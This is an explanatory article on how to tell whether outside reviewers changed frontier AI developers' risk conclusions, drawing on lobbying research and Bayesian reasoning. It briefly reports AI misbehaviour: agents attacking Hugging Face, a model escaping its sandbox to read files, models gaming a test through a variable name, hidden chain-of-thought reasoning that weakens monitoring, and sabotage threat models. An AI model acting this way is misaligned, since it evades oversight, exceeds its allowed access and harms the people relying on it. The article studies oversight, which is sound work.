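# How to tell whether external review changed an AI developer's risk conclusion

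## External review of a developer's risk conclusion

In AI safety, external review means asking people outside an AI company to examine the company's case that a model is safe enough to use or release. The company is usually a frontier developer, one that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities, assesses the safeguards around it and reaches a risk conclusion, for example that the risk is very low or that the model falls below a danger threshold. Outside reviewers comment on that conclusion or the work behind it, and the company can reject what they say.

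### Thresholds, reports and verdicts

A developer reaches its risk conclusion under a safety framework, its written policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when a model acquires them. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI began revising the framework in August 2026, a month after the company's AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic uses its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Both policies concern only the worst outcomes. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, such as existential threats and the destabilization of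 global systems.

A capability threshold in a framework describes what a model would have to be able to do before stricter rules apply. OpenAI tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must have them in place during development. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity.

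Deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold takes judgement at nearly every step. OpenAI runs automated tests, with scores fixed beforehand as warning signs, then combines the results with what it calls holistic judgment of all the evidence. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would settle whether a model has crossed one. Its threshold for automated AI research shows why. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, to two years of progress in one, for reasons that plausibly trace back to automation. In Anthropic's worked example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9; at double the pace, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9 = 81. Judging whether automation has doubled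 the pace requires estimates of the normal pace, the present pace and the share of the difference that AI caused, and competent people can disagree about each.

Developers publish their reasoning in two main forms. A system card comes out with a model and reports its tests and safeguards. A risk report is an argument about how much catastrophic risk the company's models pose, and Anthropic issues one every three to six months instead of one per model. For the threat of misalignment, that is, of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is built on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, another that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Laying out the case this way lets a critic attack one claim and ask how much of the conclusion still stands. (The August report also has a section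 in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment. That is not external review.)

A developer can be right about the level of risk but wrong about whether its models have crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone asking whether a review changed a developer's conclusion therefore has to specify whether they mean the conclusion about the level of risk or the one about the threshold.

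### Who decides inside the company

OpenAI's central body is the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee drawn from across the company. It receives a Capabilities Report with the test results and, where a model needs protections, a Safeguards Report on how well they work. It then recommends a course of action. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and may reject its recommendations or act without the group. The board of directors can reverse a decision where necessary, and its Safety and Security Committee can call for reports and review decisions. The same two bodies still had these roles in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), although the company had by then added new safety reviews between the stages of a model's development.

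The Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for their opinion on the material it is reviewing, but it has no general duty to do so. If it does ask, it considers their opinion as one part of the evidence.

At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the company usually seeks comments from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, then make what Anthropic describes as the ultimate determination of whether the assessment is adequate. They have the internal feedback and whatever external feedback has arrived by then, so they may approve a report before an outside reviewer has finished. Afterwards they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that has a say in who sits on the board. These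 two bodies must approve the report themselves only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway.

Outside reviewers have no vote or veto at either company, which is what "non-binding" means. They can object, recommend a further test or, if the terms allow it, tell the public that the company is wrong, but they cannot stop a release or change the company's conclusion. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has likened its closest outside evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The evaluators resemble bank examiners more in their access than in their authority, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can compel the bank to act. Anthropic says it hopes reviewers' judgments will carry weight with the public and its own employees, and it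 calls the arrangement an experiment.

A non-binding review can strongly influence a developer's risk conclusion. Executives may find an objection convincing, or may not want to publish a conclusion that a respected reviewer is about to dispute. But people inside the company make the decision, and readers cannot tell from the published conclusion whether a reviewer influenced them.

### Three kinds of outside work

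"External review" can refer to reviews of quite different scope. In 2025, METR published its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, roughly the danger that a model would covertly work against the people relying on it. METR criticised the evidence and arguments Anthropic had presented. It drew an important distinction between this kind of review and a holistic assessment, in which the outsider independently builds a case for risk or for safety.

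Reviewing the developer's written case lets an outsider assess the risk conclusion directly. The reviewer reads the argument, often including passages withheld from the public, questions staff and says whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The review is limited because the developer has chosen which threats to discuss and supplied most of the facts. METR acknowledged in 2025 that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and that its methods would be unreliable if a company were determined to game the review.

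A methodology review is narrower, because the reviewer examines how the developer tests and gives no independent verdict on the model's overall risk. METR carried out one for OpenAI in 2025, before the release of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) anyone can download and alter. To find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model, OpenAI's researchers trained a version to comply with unsafe requests, trained it further on material relevant to biological risk and hacking, and measured the result against the High threshold. METR examined that procedure within limits set by OpenAI. Its recommendations had to concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data.

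METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether it should be released. OpenAI asked METR to check whether the company's justification of its criteria for the High threshold was clear, but not whether it was valid. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. A methodology review can improve the evidence for such a conclusion, and may change the conclusion as a result, but if the reviewer does not comment on the conclusion, that does not mean the reviewer agrees with it.

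An outsider who builds an independent case chooses which threats to examine, gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion without relying on the developer's argument for structure. This is the most demanding kind of review and needs the most access. It can reveal a danger that the developer did not think to address, and it gives the public a second conclusion to compare with the developer's.

Much outside testing falls short of that but still produces new evidence. For the same gpt-oss release, OpenAI had SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, run benchmarks, biological design tasks and challenges for AI agents, and try manually to elicit harmful help. SecureBio found that the maliciously trained version generally did better than an unaltered DeepSeek R1-0528, then a leading open model, but worse than OpenAI's o3 in reliability and depth. OpenAI later compared its model with two newer open models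 and judged them competitive with it. SecureBio supplied measurements, while OpenAI extended the comparison and decided what the results meant.

One project may also combine several kinds of work. METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's written case was part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research, for which Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data.

### The reviewers and who chooses them

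METR, which takes donations, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's testing methods. Both companies have also used SecureBio for its expertise in biological risk. The UK AI Security Institute, a publicly funded British government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Individual academics also take part. The computer scientist Daniel Kang was the third reviewer of OpenAI's gpt-oss method, alongside METR and SecureBio. Commercial firms have become involved more recently, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as one of the company's evaluators.

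A nonprofit can still charge a developer for a review. A reviewer whose reputation depends on being invited back also has a reason to be lenient, whether or not it is paid. Anthropic tries to address this in its selection rules, under which external reviewers of its risk reports should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who conduct the review may not have a financial interest or close personal ties there.

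The developer still chooses the reviewers. Anthropic picks its reviewers after consulting the board and needs the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a real check but part of the company's own governance. OpenAI likewise engaged the reviewers of its gpt-oss method itself and decided what they should review. No company appoints a government institute, but the institute also depends on the developer's cooperation where the law does not compel access.

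In autumn 2026, amid worry about this dependence, both companies began to admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported concern among researchers that leading laboratories could sway independent reviews by restricting publication and controlling sensitive information. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported similar doubts about the narrower access OpenAI gave staff from four organisations.

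### What an outsider can read

Someone without access to the company can normally read the developer's safety framework, its system card and, if it writes one, the public version of its risk report. OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, its capability results and its reasons for deploying a major model, though it may redact or summarize them. Developers have published some other documents because of legal requirements, including the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May with Californian and European rules in mind. The reviewer may also have published a statement.

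Developers mostly don't publish the documents that would show how they reached a decision. At OpenAI, these include the full Capabilities and Safeguards Reports and the record of the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, of which employees can request a summary. At Anthropic, they include internal feedback on a draft and the unredacted risk report, which the company shares with at least 200 employees. Anthropic says it withholds some material because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. These reasons are stronger for withholding a description of a security weakness than for withholding a record of which objection led to which edit, but developers rarely publish such records either. METR's gpt-oss review at first referred to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's research paper and the published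 version. OpenAI, which treats the content of pre-release drafts as confidential, asked METR to remove the reference, and METR did.

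## What counts as a change, and why the final outcome alone cannot show it

A review can leave a developer's risk conclusion unchanged and still alter the tests behind it, the safeguards around the model, or the company's work on its next model. Anyone who claims that a review changed something has to say what changed, because each kind of change must be checked differently.

### What a review can change

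A changed verdict is the most visible kind of change. To test for one, a reader compares the developer's conclusions before and after the review, about the same model and the same threshold. Successive publications rarely allow that comparison, because each usually concerns a new model. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for that release that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research, as it had concluded about Claude Mythos 5 in June. The verdicts match, but they concern different models, so comparing them does not show whether a review changed either verdict.

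A developer can also keep its conclusion but become less confident in it. According to Anthropic's September card, the company's August 2026 risk report still called the risk from automated research low, but with less confidence than before. Anthropic's models had outgrown its most concrete tests, and the company saw early signs that research might be speeding up. A reader can detect this kind of change by comparing the developer's stated uncertainty, and its reasons for it, before and after the review.

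The argument changes when the developer supports its verdict with different premises. Suppose a developer first argues that a model is safe because it cannot hide its actions. After a reviewer objects, the developer argues that the model could hide some actions but that monitoring would catch the dangerous ones. The verdict is the same, but a critic would now have to challenge the claim about monitoring. A reader can check for such a change by listing the premises in each version, and if the lists match, only the wording has changed.

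External review changes the evidence when a reviewer's question, request or experiment leads to a new result or corrects an existing one. For example, an outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 observed the model exploiting a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it was running, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and reported it for transparency. The partner's work gave readers a new fact, whether or not it affected the verdict.

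Safeguards and release decisions can change separately from the verdict. Anthropic concluded that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 crosses its CB-2 threshold, which concerns the development of novel chemical and biological weapons. It still gave both models broader safeguards than it gave weaker models such as Claude Opus 5, and someone who looked only at the verdict would have missed that. To find changes of this kind, a reader can compare the safeguards, access rules and launch date planned before the review with those the company adopted.

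Some effects of external review appear only when the developer assesses its next model. A reviewer may recommend a test that takes months to build, so the developer cannot run it before launch but adopts it afterwards. In research on lobbying, *The Question of Interest Group Influence* (Dür and De Bièvre, 2008) separates the official position that a public authority takes from the policy it then implements. A company can likewise accept a recommendation and never act on it, or decline it and quietly follow it a year later. Review counts as having changed later practice if the developer's next assessment contains the new step and the company had not already planned to add it.

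### Influence, agreement, consultation and credit

A review's influence is the difference between what the developer concluded or did with the review (Y₁) and what it would have concluded or done without it (Y₀). A change after a review does not establish influence, because the change might have happened anyway. Lobbying influence is also usually defined causally. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) uses the political scientist Jack Nagel's definition, under which an actor has influence when its preferences about an outcome help to cause that outcome.

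On this definition, a verdict can change without any influence from the reviewer, if the developer was about to change it anyway, or stay the same because of the reviewer's influence. Dür describes lobbyists who fail to move a policy toward their own position but stop rival lobbyists from moving it further away. A reviewer might likewise keep a verdict in place when others in the company are pressing for a more reassuring one, and the published verdict would look as if the review had had no effect.

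A reviewer and a developer may agree because they looked at the same facts, so agreement alone is not evidence that the review influenced the developer. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, Anthropic gave it the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR relied mainly on these and on what it already knew about earlier models. Groups that share most of their information will often agree even if neither influences the other. Their agreement can still give the public a reason to trust the conclusion, particularly if the reviewer ran its own tests, but the reviewer has then corroborated the conclusion without changing it.

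Developers also consult outsiders without making clear what the consultation changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new biology test in which the model predicts how mutations affect the working of a human protein called SHP2. OpenAI chose a score of 0.60, where 1 means perfect prediction, as a warning sign for its Critical threshold. It says internal discussions and a survey of 14 external experts informed the choice, but it does not give the figure it had in mind before the survey, so readers cannot tell whether the experts changed it. Even if they did, they may not have affected the verdict. Astra's best score was 0.40, which is below 0.60 and would also have been below an initial figure of 0.50 or 0.80.

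A developer's credit to its reviewers is weak evidence for a different reason. Anthropic writes that external evaluators' input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions, but this describes a general process and doesn't name a determination that their input changed. Companies have a motive to overstate reviewers' influence, since readers may trust a conclusion more if outsiders helped reach it. They also have a motive to understate it, because crediting a reviewer with finding a flaw means admitting that the flaw was there.

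### When the developer anticipates, or the reviewer moves

Developers may write more carefully simply because they know a review is coming. Dür gives the example of the EU's Common Agricultural Policy, where the European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react to any reform it proposes. The lobbies can therefore shape a proposal before commenting on it. A company that expects outsiders to read its risk report may likewise run an extra test or drop a weak claim before sending out the draft. The reviewer then finds little to object to, so the final version looks much like the draft.

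Whether this counts as influence depends on what "without the review" means. The reviewer's comments had no influence, but the whole arrangement had some, because it included the company's expectation that outsiders would read the draft. These two kinds of influence need different evidence. The influence of comments can be traced through the reviewer's objections and the edits that followed, while the effect of expecting a review might be visible in the instructions to the drafters, or in differences between the reports that a company expected outsiders to examine and those it did not.

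The reviewer, rather than the developer, may have changed position. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking that a risk is moderate, sees more data from the developer, and ends up agreeing that the risk is low. The published documents would show the same agreement as if the developer had given way. Dür and De Bièvre acknowledge that actors may change their preferences as they deal with one another, and this makes final positions a poor guide to initial ones. The reviewer may have moved for a good reason, such as better data, or for a bad one, such as hoping for another invitation.

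A dated record of the reviewer's first view would show who changed position, though it too can mislead. Dür and De Bièvre point out that people who are bargaining have reason to exaggerate their demands. If a reviewer asks for ten changes hoping to get four, and the company makes four, a reader of the record will wrongly think the reviewer mostly failed.

### The counterfactual problem, step by step

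The argument against inferring influence from a final outcome runs as follows:

1. A review influenced a conclusion only if the developer would have concluded something different without it.
2. If the review took place, nobody observes what the developer would have concluded about that model without it.
3. People outside the company therefore have to infer the missing outcome from other evidence, such as an earlier draft, a dated objection or a record of the decision.
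4. A final outcome published alone comes without that evidence.
5. Causes other than the review could have produced the same final outcome.
6. So the final outcome alone cannot show whether the review had any influence.

Step 5, the factual premise, holds because companies change their minds for many ordinary reasons, including finding their own mistakes. OpenAI used to test models by giving them five candidate proteins and asking which would bind to a target. The test was not supposed to reveal that exactly one candidate was right. When OpenAI analysed transcripts, it found that some interim versions of its model had inferred this from a variable name containing "single_true". The flaw contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test, which it had already been working to replace. An outside reviewer could well have spotted the same flaw. If one had been examining the test at the time,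 readers who knew only that OpenAI had dropped it might have credited the reviewer.

Colleagues inside the company also raise objections, which the public rarely sees. Incidents during testing can supply new evidence. Anthropic says it raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI imposed stricter controls on training and testing after the Hugging Face attack. Even when a change did come from outside, a different reviewer may have prompted it. SecureBio and the testing company Irregular both worked on Astra, for example, so a reader who knew only that outside testing had changed something could not tell which of them was responsible.

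More than one of these explanations can sometimes be true. The political scientist David Collier makes this point, drawing on work by Sherry Zaks, in a 2019 addendum to his guide to tracing causes, *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011). Suppose an employee and an outside reviewer independently raise the same objection, and either of them alone would have persuaded the company. The company would then have changed its conclusion even without the reviewer. On the counterfactual definition, the reviewer had no influence, although the objection was correct and the company acted on it. This is the right answer if the question is whether outside review made a difference, which is separate from whether the reviewer did good work.

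Comparing many assessments could in principle get around step 2. If a random half of all new models received an outside review and the rest did not, the average difference in verdicts would estimate the influence of review, even though nobody saw both outcomes for any one model. Dür calls for larger datasets on lobbying, partly so that researchers can judge whether findings from a few cases are typical. But developers decide which AI models outsiders review. They may choose the most capable or controversial, so reviewed and unreviewed models would differ from the start. There are also few frontier developers, and so few cases.

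Readers can't tell whether external review prompted a published revision if the developer leaves out the reason for it. OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and revised its section on alignment six days later. Among other things, OpenAI expanded on the limits of its tests, explaining that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The change log shows what OpenAI changed and when, but not who prompted it. It could have been an outside critic, an invited reviewer or an OpenAI researcher rereading the text.

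### What research on lobbying offers

Political scientists have struggled with a similar problem for decades, because lobbyists also try to change decisions that other people make, often in private. Dür compares three methods used in the field to measure influence, and each has a counterpart in the study of external review.

Researchers who measure preference attainment look at how close the outcome came to what an actor wanted. In a more careful version, Schneider and Baltz also took account of where the decision-maker had started. If P is the position the actor wanted, D₀ the decision-maker's initial position and D₁ its final position, then

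influence = |P − D₀| − |P − D₁|.

Suppose that, on an invented ten-point risk scale, a reviewer puts a model at 6 and the developer publishes a verdict of 4. If the developer's draft verdict was 2, the formula gives |6 − 2| − |6 − 4| = 4 − 2 = 2, so the developer moved two points toward the reviewer. If the draft verdict was already 4, the formula gives 2 − 2 = 0. The public sees a 6 and a 4 in both cases and can't tell them apart without D₀, the developer's position before the review. Even a reader who knows D₀ has trouble ruling out other reasons for the movement, and Dür thinks the method is likely to overestimate influence. The method's great advantage is that it can detect secret lobbying, provided the lobbying affected the outcome.

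A simpler method is to ask people who they think had influence, which political scientists call measuring attributed influence. This covers every channel, including informal ones that leave no documents. But the answers reflect perceptions, and people have reasons to slant them. In European trade policy, campaign groups complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of campaign groups. Such surveys also tend not to show what the influential party changed. A developer's thanks to its reviewers and a reviewer's claim of success are both evidence of this kind, and neither is worth much without a specific change that someone else can check.

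Process tracing means following a decision step by step and looking for the links between cause and outcome. Dür cites a study by Maria Green Cowles, who argued that an industrialists' group, the European Round Table, had helped bring about the Single European Act. She pointed to the group's access to key decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions and the timing of its activities. Someone studying an external review would likewise check whether the reviewer had access to the people deciding, whether its points reappeared in the text, and in what order events happened.

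The main weakness of process tracing is that the record usually has gaps. A researcher who finds no trace of a conversation may conclude that it never took place, when the participants kept no notes or did not release them. Dür therefore expects the method to underestimate influence. Researchers also disagree about how much influence is enough to matter. In one study he discusses, an oil companies' forum had avoided a compensation fund that it vehemently opposed, yet the study's author judged it not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür objects that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. People could disagree in the same way about a reviewer who corrects a dozen technical errors but does not change the verdict. They can largely resolve the disagreement by saying whether they mean influence on the verdict, the evidence or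 something else.

Process tracing tends to underestimate influence, while preference attainment tends to overestimate it, so Dür suggests combining the two methods. He concedes that researchers would then have no obvious way to reconcile conflicting results.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Collier sets out four tests for judging evidence about a process, building on work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in whether passing is necessary, sufficient, both or neither for accepting a causal explanation. The examples in the table apply them to the hypothesis that a reviewer's comments changed a developer's verdict.

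| Test | If the evidence passes | If it fails | Example from external review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind (neither necessary nor sufficient) | The hypothesis becomes slightly more plausible | The hypothesis becomes slightly less plausible | The developer thanks the reviewer in the system card |
| Hoop (necessary) | The hypothesis survives | The hypothesis is out | The comments reached the company before it settled the verdict |
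| Smoking gun (sufficient) | The hypothesis is very likely true | The hypothesis becomes somewhat less plausible | A dated internal note gives the reviewer's objection as a decisive reason for the new verdict |
| Doubly decisive (both) | The hypothesis is very likely true and its rivals are out | The hypothesis is out | A complete record of the decision shows that this objection alone reversed a verdict everyone else had approved |

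Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer is killed. The guard dog's silence is a straw in the wind because it suggests, but does not prove, that the dog knew the person who took the horse, possibly the trainer himself. Someone drugged the stable boy by hiding opium in his curry, which only a member of the trainer's household could have done. Simpson, an outsider, therefore fails a hoop test and is ruled out as a suspect.

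Hoop tests are useful for external review because they often need only dates. Anthropic's executives may approve a risk report before an outside reviewer has finished. If they do, and never reopen the decision, comments that arrive later cannot have changed it. Those comments could still have changed the company's later practice, and the company may have written its draft more carefully because it expected them. A hoop test eliminates only the hypothesis that fails it, so it matters to say in advance what the review is supposed to have changed.

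Assigning evidence to one of these tests takes judgement. In the story, the investigators find the dead trainer with a surgical knife. Collier notes that the knife is a smoking gun if it is so unusual that he must have meant to harm the horse, and a straw in the wind if it is only somewhat odd. Wording in a revised risk report requires the same judgement. If the developer adds a general sentence about uncertainty after a reviewer asks for one, the timing could be a coincidence, because companies often add such sentences. Coincidence would be a much less plausible explanation if the revision repeated the reviewer's unusual calculation, including an arithmetic error.

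Bennett observes that social science rarely offers a single test that both confirms one explanation and rules out the others, though several weaker tests together may be as conclusive. Holmes rules out the two human suspects, then finds four modest clues that point to the horse. To show that a review mattered, an investigator could similarly use dated records to rule out new incidents and internal critics as causes, then look for evidence that points to the reviewer's objection. This works only if the investigator has thought of all the plausible alternative explanations, and someone outside the company may not know what they are.

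### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem shows how much a piece of evidence should change a reader's belief. In his addendum, Collier recommends Bayesian methods as an improvement on his own table, partly because they replace yes-or-no categories with degrees. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Let H be the hypothesis that a review changed something in the developer's conclusion or in the case for it, and let E be a piece of evidence. Then

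P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

Suppose a reader starts by giving H a probability of 0.30. The developer then publishes a system card with a line to the effect that outside findings were "consistent" with its assessment. Assume that the reader would expect such a line with probability 0.8 if the review had changed something and 0.9 if it had not. The first figure is a little lower because a company that did change something will sometimes describe the change instead. The new probability is

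0.8 × 0.30 ÷ (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.70) = 0.24 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.28.

The reader has learned almost nothing, and the little there is points away from influence.

Now suppose that the reviewer instead documents how its question produced a new finding and led the developer to rewrite a section. The reader might expect such an account with probability 0.4 if the review had changed something, since many reviewers cannot publish that much detail. Without influence the probability might be 0.02, which allows for a reviewer who is mistaken about the cause, or a company that was about to make the discovery itself. This gives

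0.4 × 0.30 ÷ (0.4 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70) = 0.12 ÷ 0.134 ≈ 0.90.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 0.4 ÷ 0.02 = 20 for the documented account and 0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.89 for the "consistent" line. A reader who started with a 0.10 probability of influence would still reach 0.69 after reading the reviewer's account. If such accounts appeared in 10% of cases without influence instead of 2%, a reader who started at 0.30 would reach only 0.63. The result is therefore quite sensitive to how easily a reviewer could give such an account if it were untrue, and dated documents help mainly by making an untrue account harder to give. The 0.90 figure also covers only the claim that *something* changed. A new finding and a rewritten section are changes in evidence and argument, and the verdict may still have been the same.

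Finding no documented account is weaker evidence than finding one. On the same assumptions, a reader who looks for an account and finds none should lower the probability that the review had influence from 0.30 to about 0.21. This drop assumes that reviewers are fairly free to publish. If confidentiality made such accounts eight times rarer, whether or not the review had influence, the probability would fall only to about 0.29.

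### "Consistent" findings in system cards

Anthropic has published lines like the "consistent" one in the example. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it assesses the risk from automated AI research as low, on the grounds that the model remains well below Anthropic's human researchers and engineers and that its ability to speed up internal research is in line with current trends. It adds that METR's external testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". In the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used almost the same sentence, writing that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion".

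Calling findings consistent with a conclusion means only that they do not contradict it, and the same findings may also be consistent with a more cautious conclusion. Anthropic could write the sentence after almost any outside test that did not directly contradict its conclusion, whether or not METR had changed anyone's mind. This is why the illustrative calculation gives the sentence such similar probabilities in the two cases.

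Anthropic prints METR's own summary later in the September card, so readers can check the claim. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and ran a few tests to supplement information from Anthropic and from its own earlier work. The model performed below expert level on an open-ended research task and on a set of conceptual arguments, both of which require a lot of judgement. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In a survey on a previous model, Anthropic's staff had put their productivity gain from AI at roughly fourfold, which METR suspected was an overestimate. All of this is consistent with Anthropic's assessment.

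Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR thought this was consistent with an above-trend increase in specific abilities relevant to AI research, while Anthropic's summary describes the model's effect on research as in line with current trends. Both can be true, because one task covers only part of AI research and, as METR noted, Anthropic may have trained its models for similar tasks. But someone who read only the summary would not know about the apparent conflict.

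METR also stated in a footnote that it had not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic's conclusion was about such a threshold. Anthropic says it based this conclusion on two of its own observations: the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff in daily use, and neither its index of model capabilities nor its internal measures showed a dramatic acceleration due to AI. It had relied on the same two grounds for Mythos 5. This makes it less likely that METR changed the verdict, but it does not rule out a smaller effect, for instance on how cautiously Anthropic worded its reasoning, because the company does not say what it thought before it received METR's findings.

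In the Astra card, OpenAI reports SecureBio's scores for the model's biological abilities and compares them with those of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but makes no claim of consistency there. For example, SecureBio tested a version of Astra that OpenAI had prepared without the usual refusals on rebuilding biological AI models from published papers. The rebuilt models reached 83% of their published performance, against 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also produced the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full credit on a test of evading the screening of DNA orders, although SecureBio's experts had doubts about its efficiency and reliability.

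These results are new evidence from outside the company, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them. However, OpenAI does not say in that passage what it did with them. It could have written the same passage whether SecureBio's results settled an internal disagreement or only confirmed what its staff already knew.

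## Comparing drafts with final reports

A draft written before a review is the closest thing to a record of what the developer would have concluded without it. METR has documented how Anthropic revised drafts of two reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic changed parts of its argument in both reports after METR objected, and METR's questions about the first report also led to new evidence, but Anthropic's conclusion about the risk stayed the same in both.

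### The Summer 2025 pilot

The first report covered Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic (2025) called the report an early pilot of the kind of argument the company expected to need for more capable models. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 did not cross the relevant threshold, so its safety policy did not yet depend on the report.

*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) summarizes Anthropic's case. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning or the evidence of its actions on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed consistent across interactions. It also examined nine ways sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe, such as leaving hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of future models,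 and argued that each added little risk.

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic shared a draft. Both organizations revised their documents several times over the next two months, and the published review covers Anthropic's 26 October version. METR agreed with Anthropic's risk conclusion. It noted in a footnote that an earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, compared with 9 minor and 3 significant issues in the published version. METR defines a minor issue as one that is very unlikely to change the key conclusion, and a significant issue as one that adds real uncertainty but does not overturn it. Neither version listed any critical issues, which METR defines as likely to affect the conclusion.

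The total fell from 23 to 12, which might suggest that Anthropic resolved 11 issues. But some of the issues in the published review were new. If METR removed R issues and added N, then

12 = 23 − R + N, so R = 11 + N.

METR does not say how many issues were new. If there were two, it would have removed 13 old ones, and if there were five, it would have removed 16. It may also have regraded some issues, which would change the minor and significant counts but not the total.

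The removal of an issue also doesn't prove that Anthropic rewrote a passage. METR could have dropped the issue because Anthropic explained something in a call, or because METR decided that its objection was mistaken. Anthropic also addressed some points that METR had raised aloud or in other messages, and the counts omit any that never entered a written version of the review. The counts therefore show that METR ended with fewer written objections than it had at some earlier stage, but not how many passages Anthropic changed because of METR.

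The 20 August draft is also an imperfect starting point, because a few METR staff had already given informal feedback, as individuals, on earlier drafts. If Anthropic used that feedback, a comparison between the August and October versions would miss its influence.

### The chain-of-thought finding

METR describes one change in enough detail to trace it from question to revision. It concerns the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers monitor this text for signs that a model is planning something it should not do. Monitoring works less well if the developer has penalised the model during training for writing such plans down, because the model may learn to leave them out of the text instead of giving them up.

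According to METR, events ran in this order:

1. Near the start of the review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Several concerned the chain of thought, including whether the model had received negative training signals for writing out reasoning about deception, cheating or other misaligned behaviour.
2. Anthropic replied that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible.
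3. METR asked for details about the extent of the pressure.
4. Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible.
5. Anthropic revised certain sections of the report in light of what it had found.

The finding mattered for Anthropic's second claim, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic had argued that to conceal a deceptive motive, the model would have to devise a strategy without writing any of it down, which seemed very unlikely given its abilities. METR replied that concealment might not need a strategy. The model could leave a misaligned goal unmentioned intuitively or because training had taught it to, and METR thought this especially plausible if there had been pressure to hide such reasoning. METR graded the point as a significant issue in the published review.

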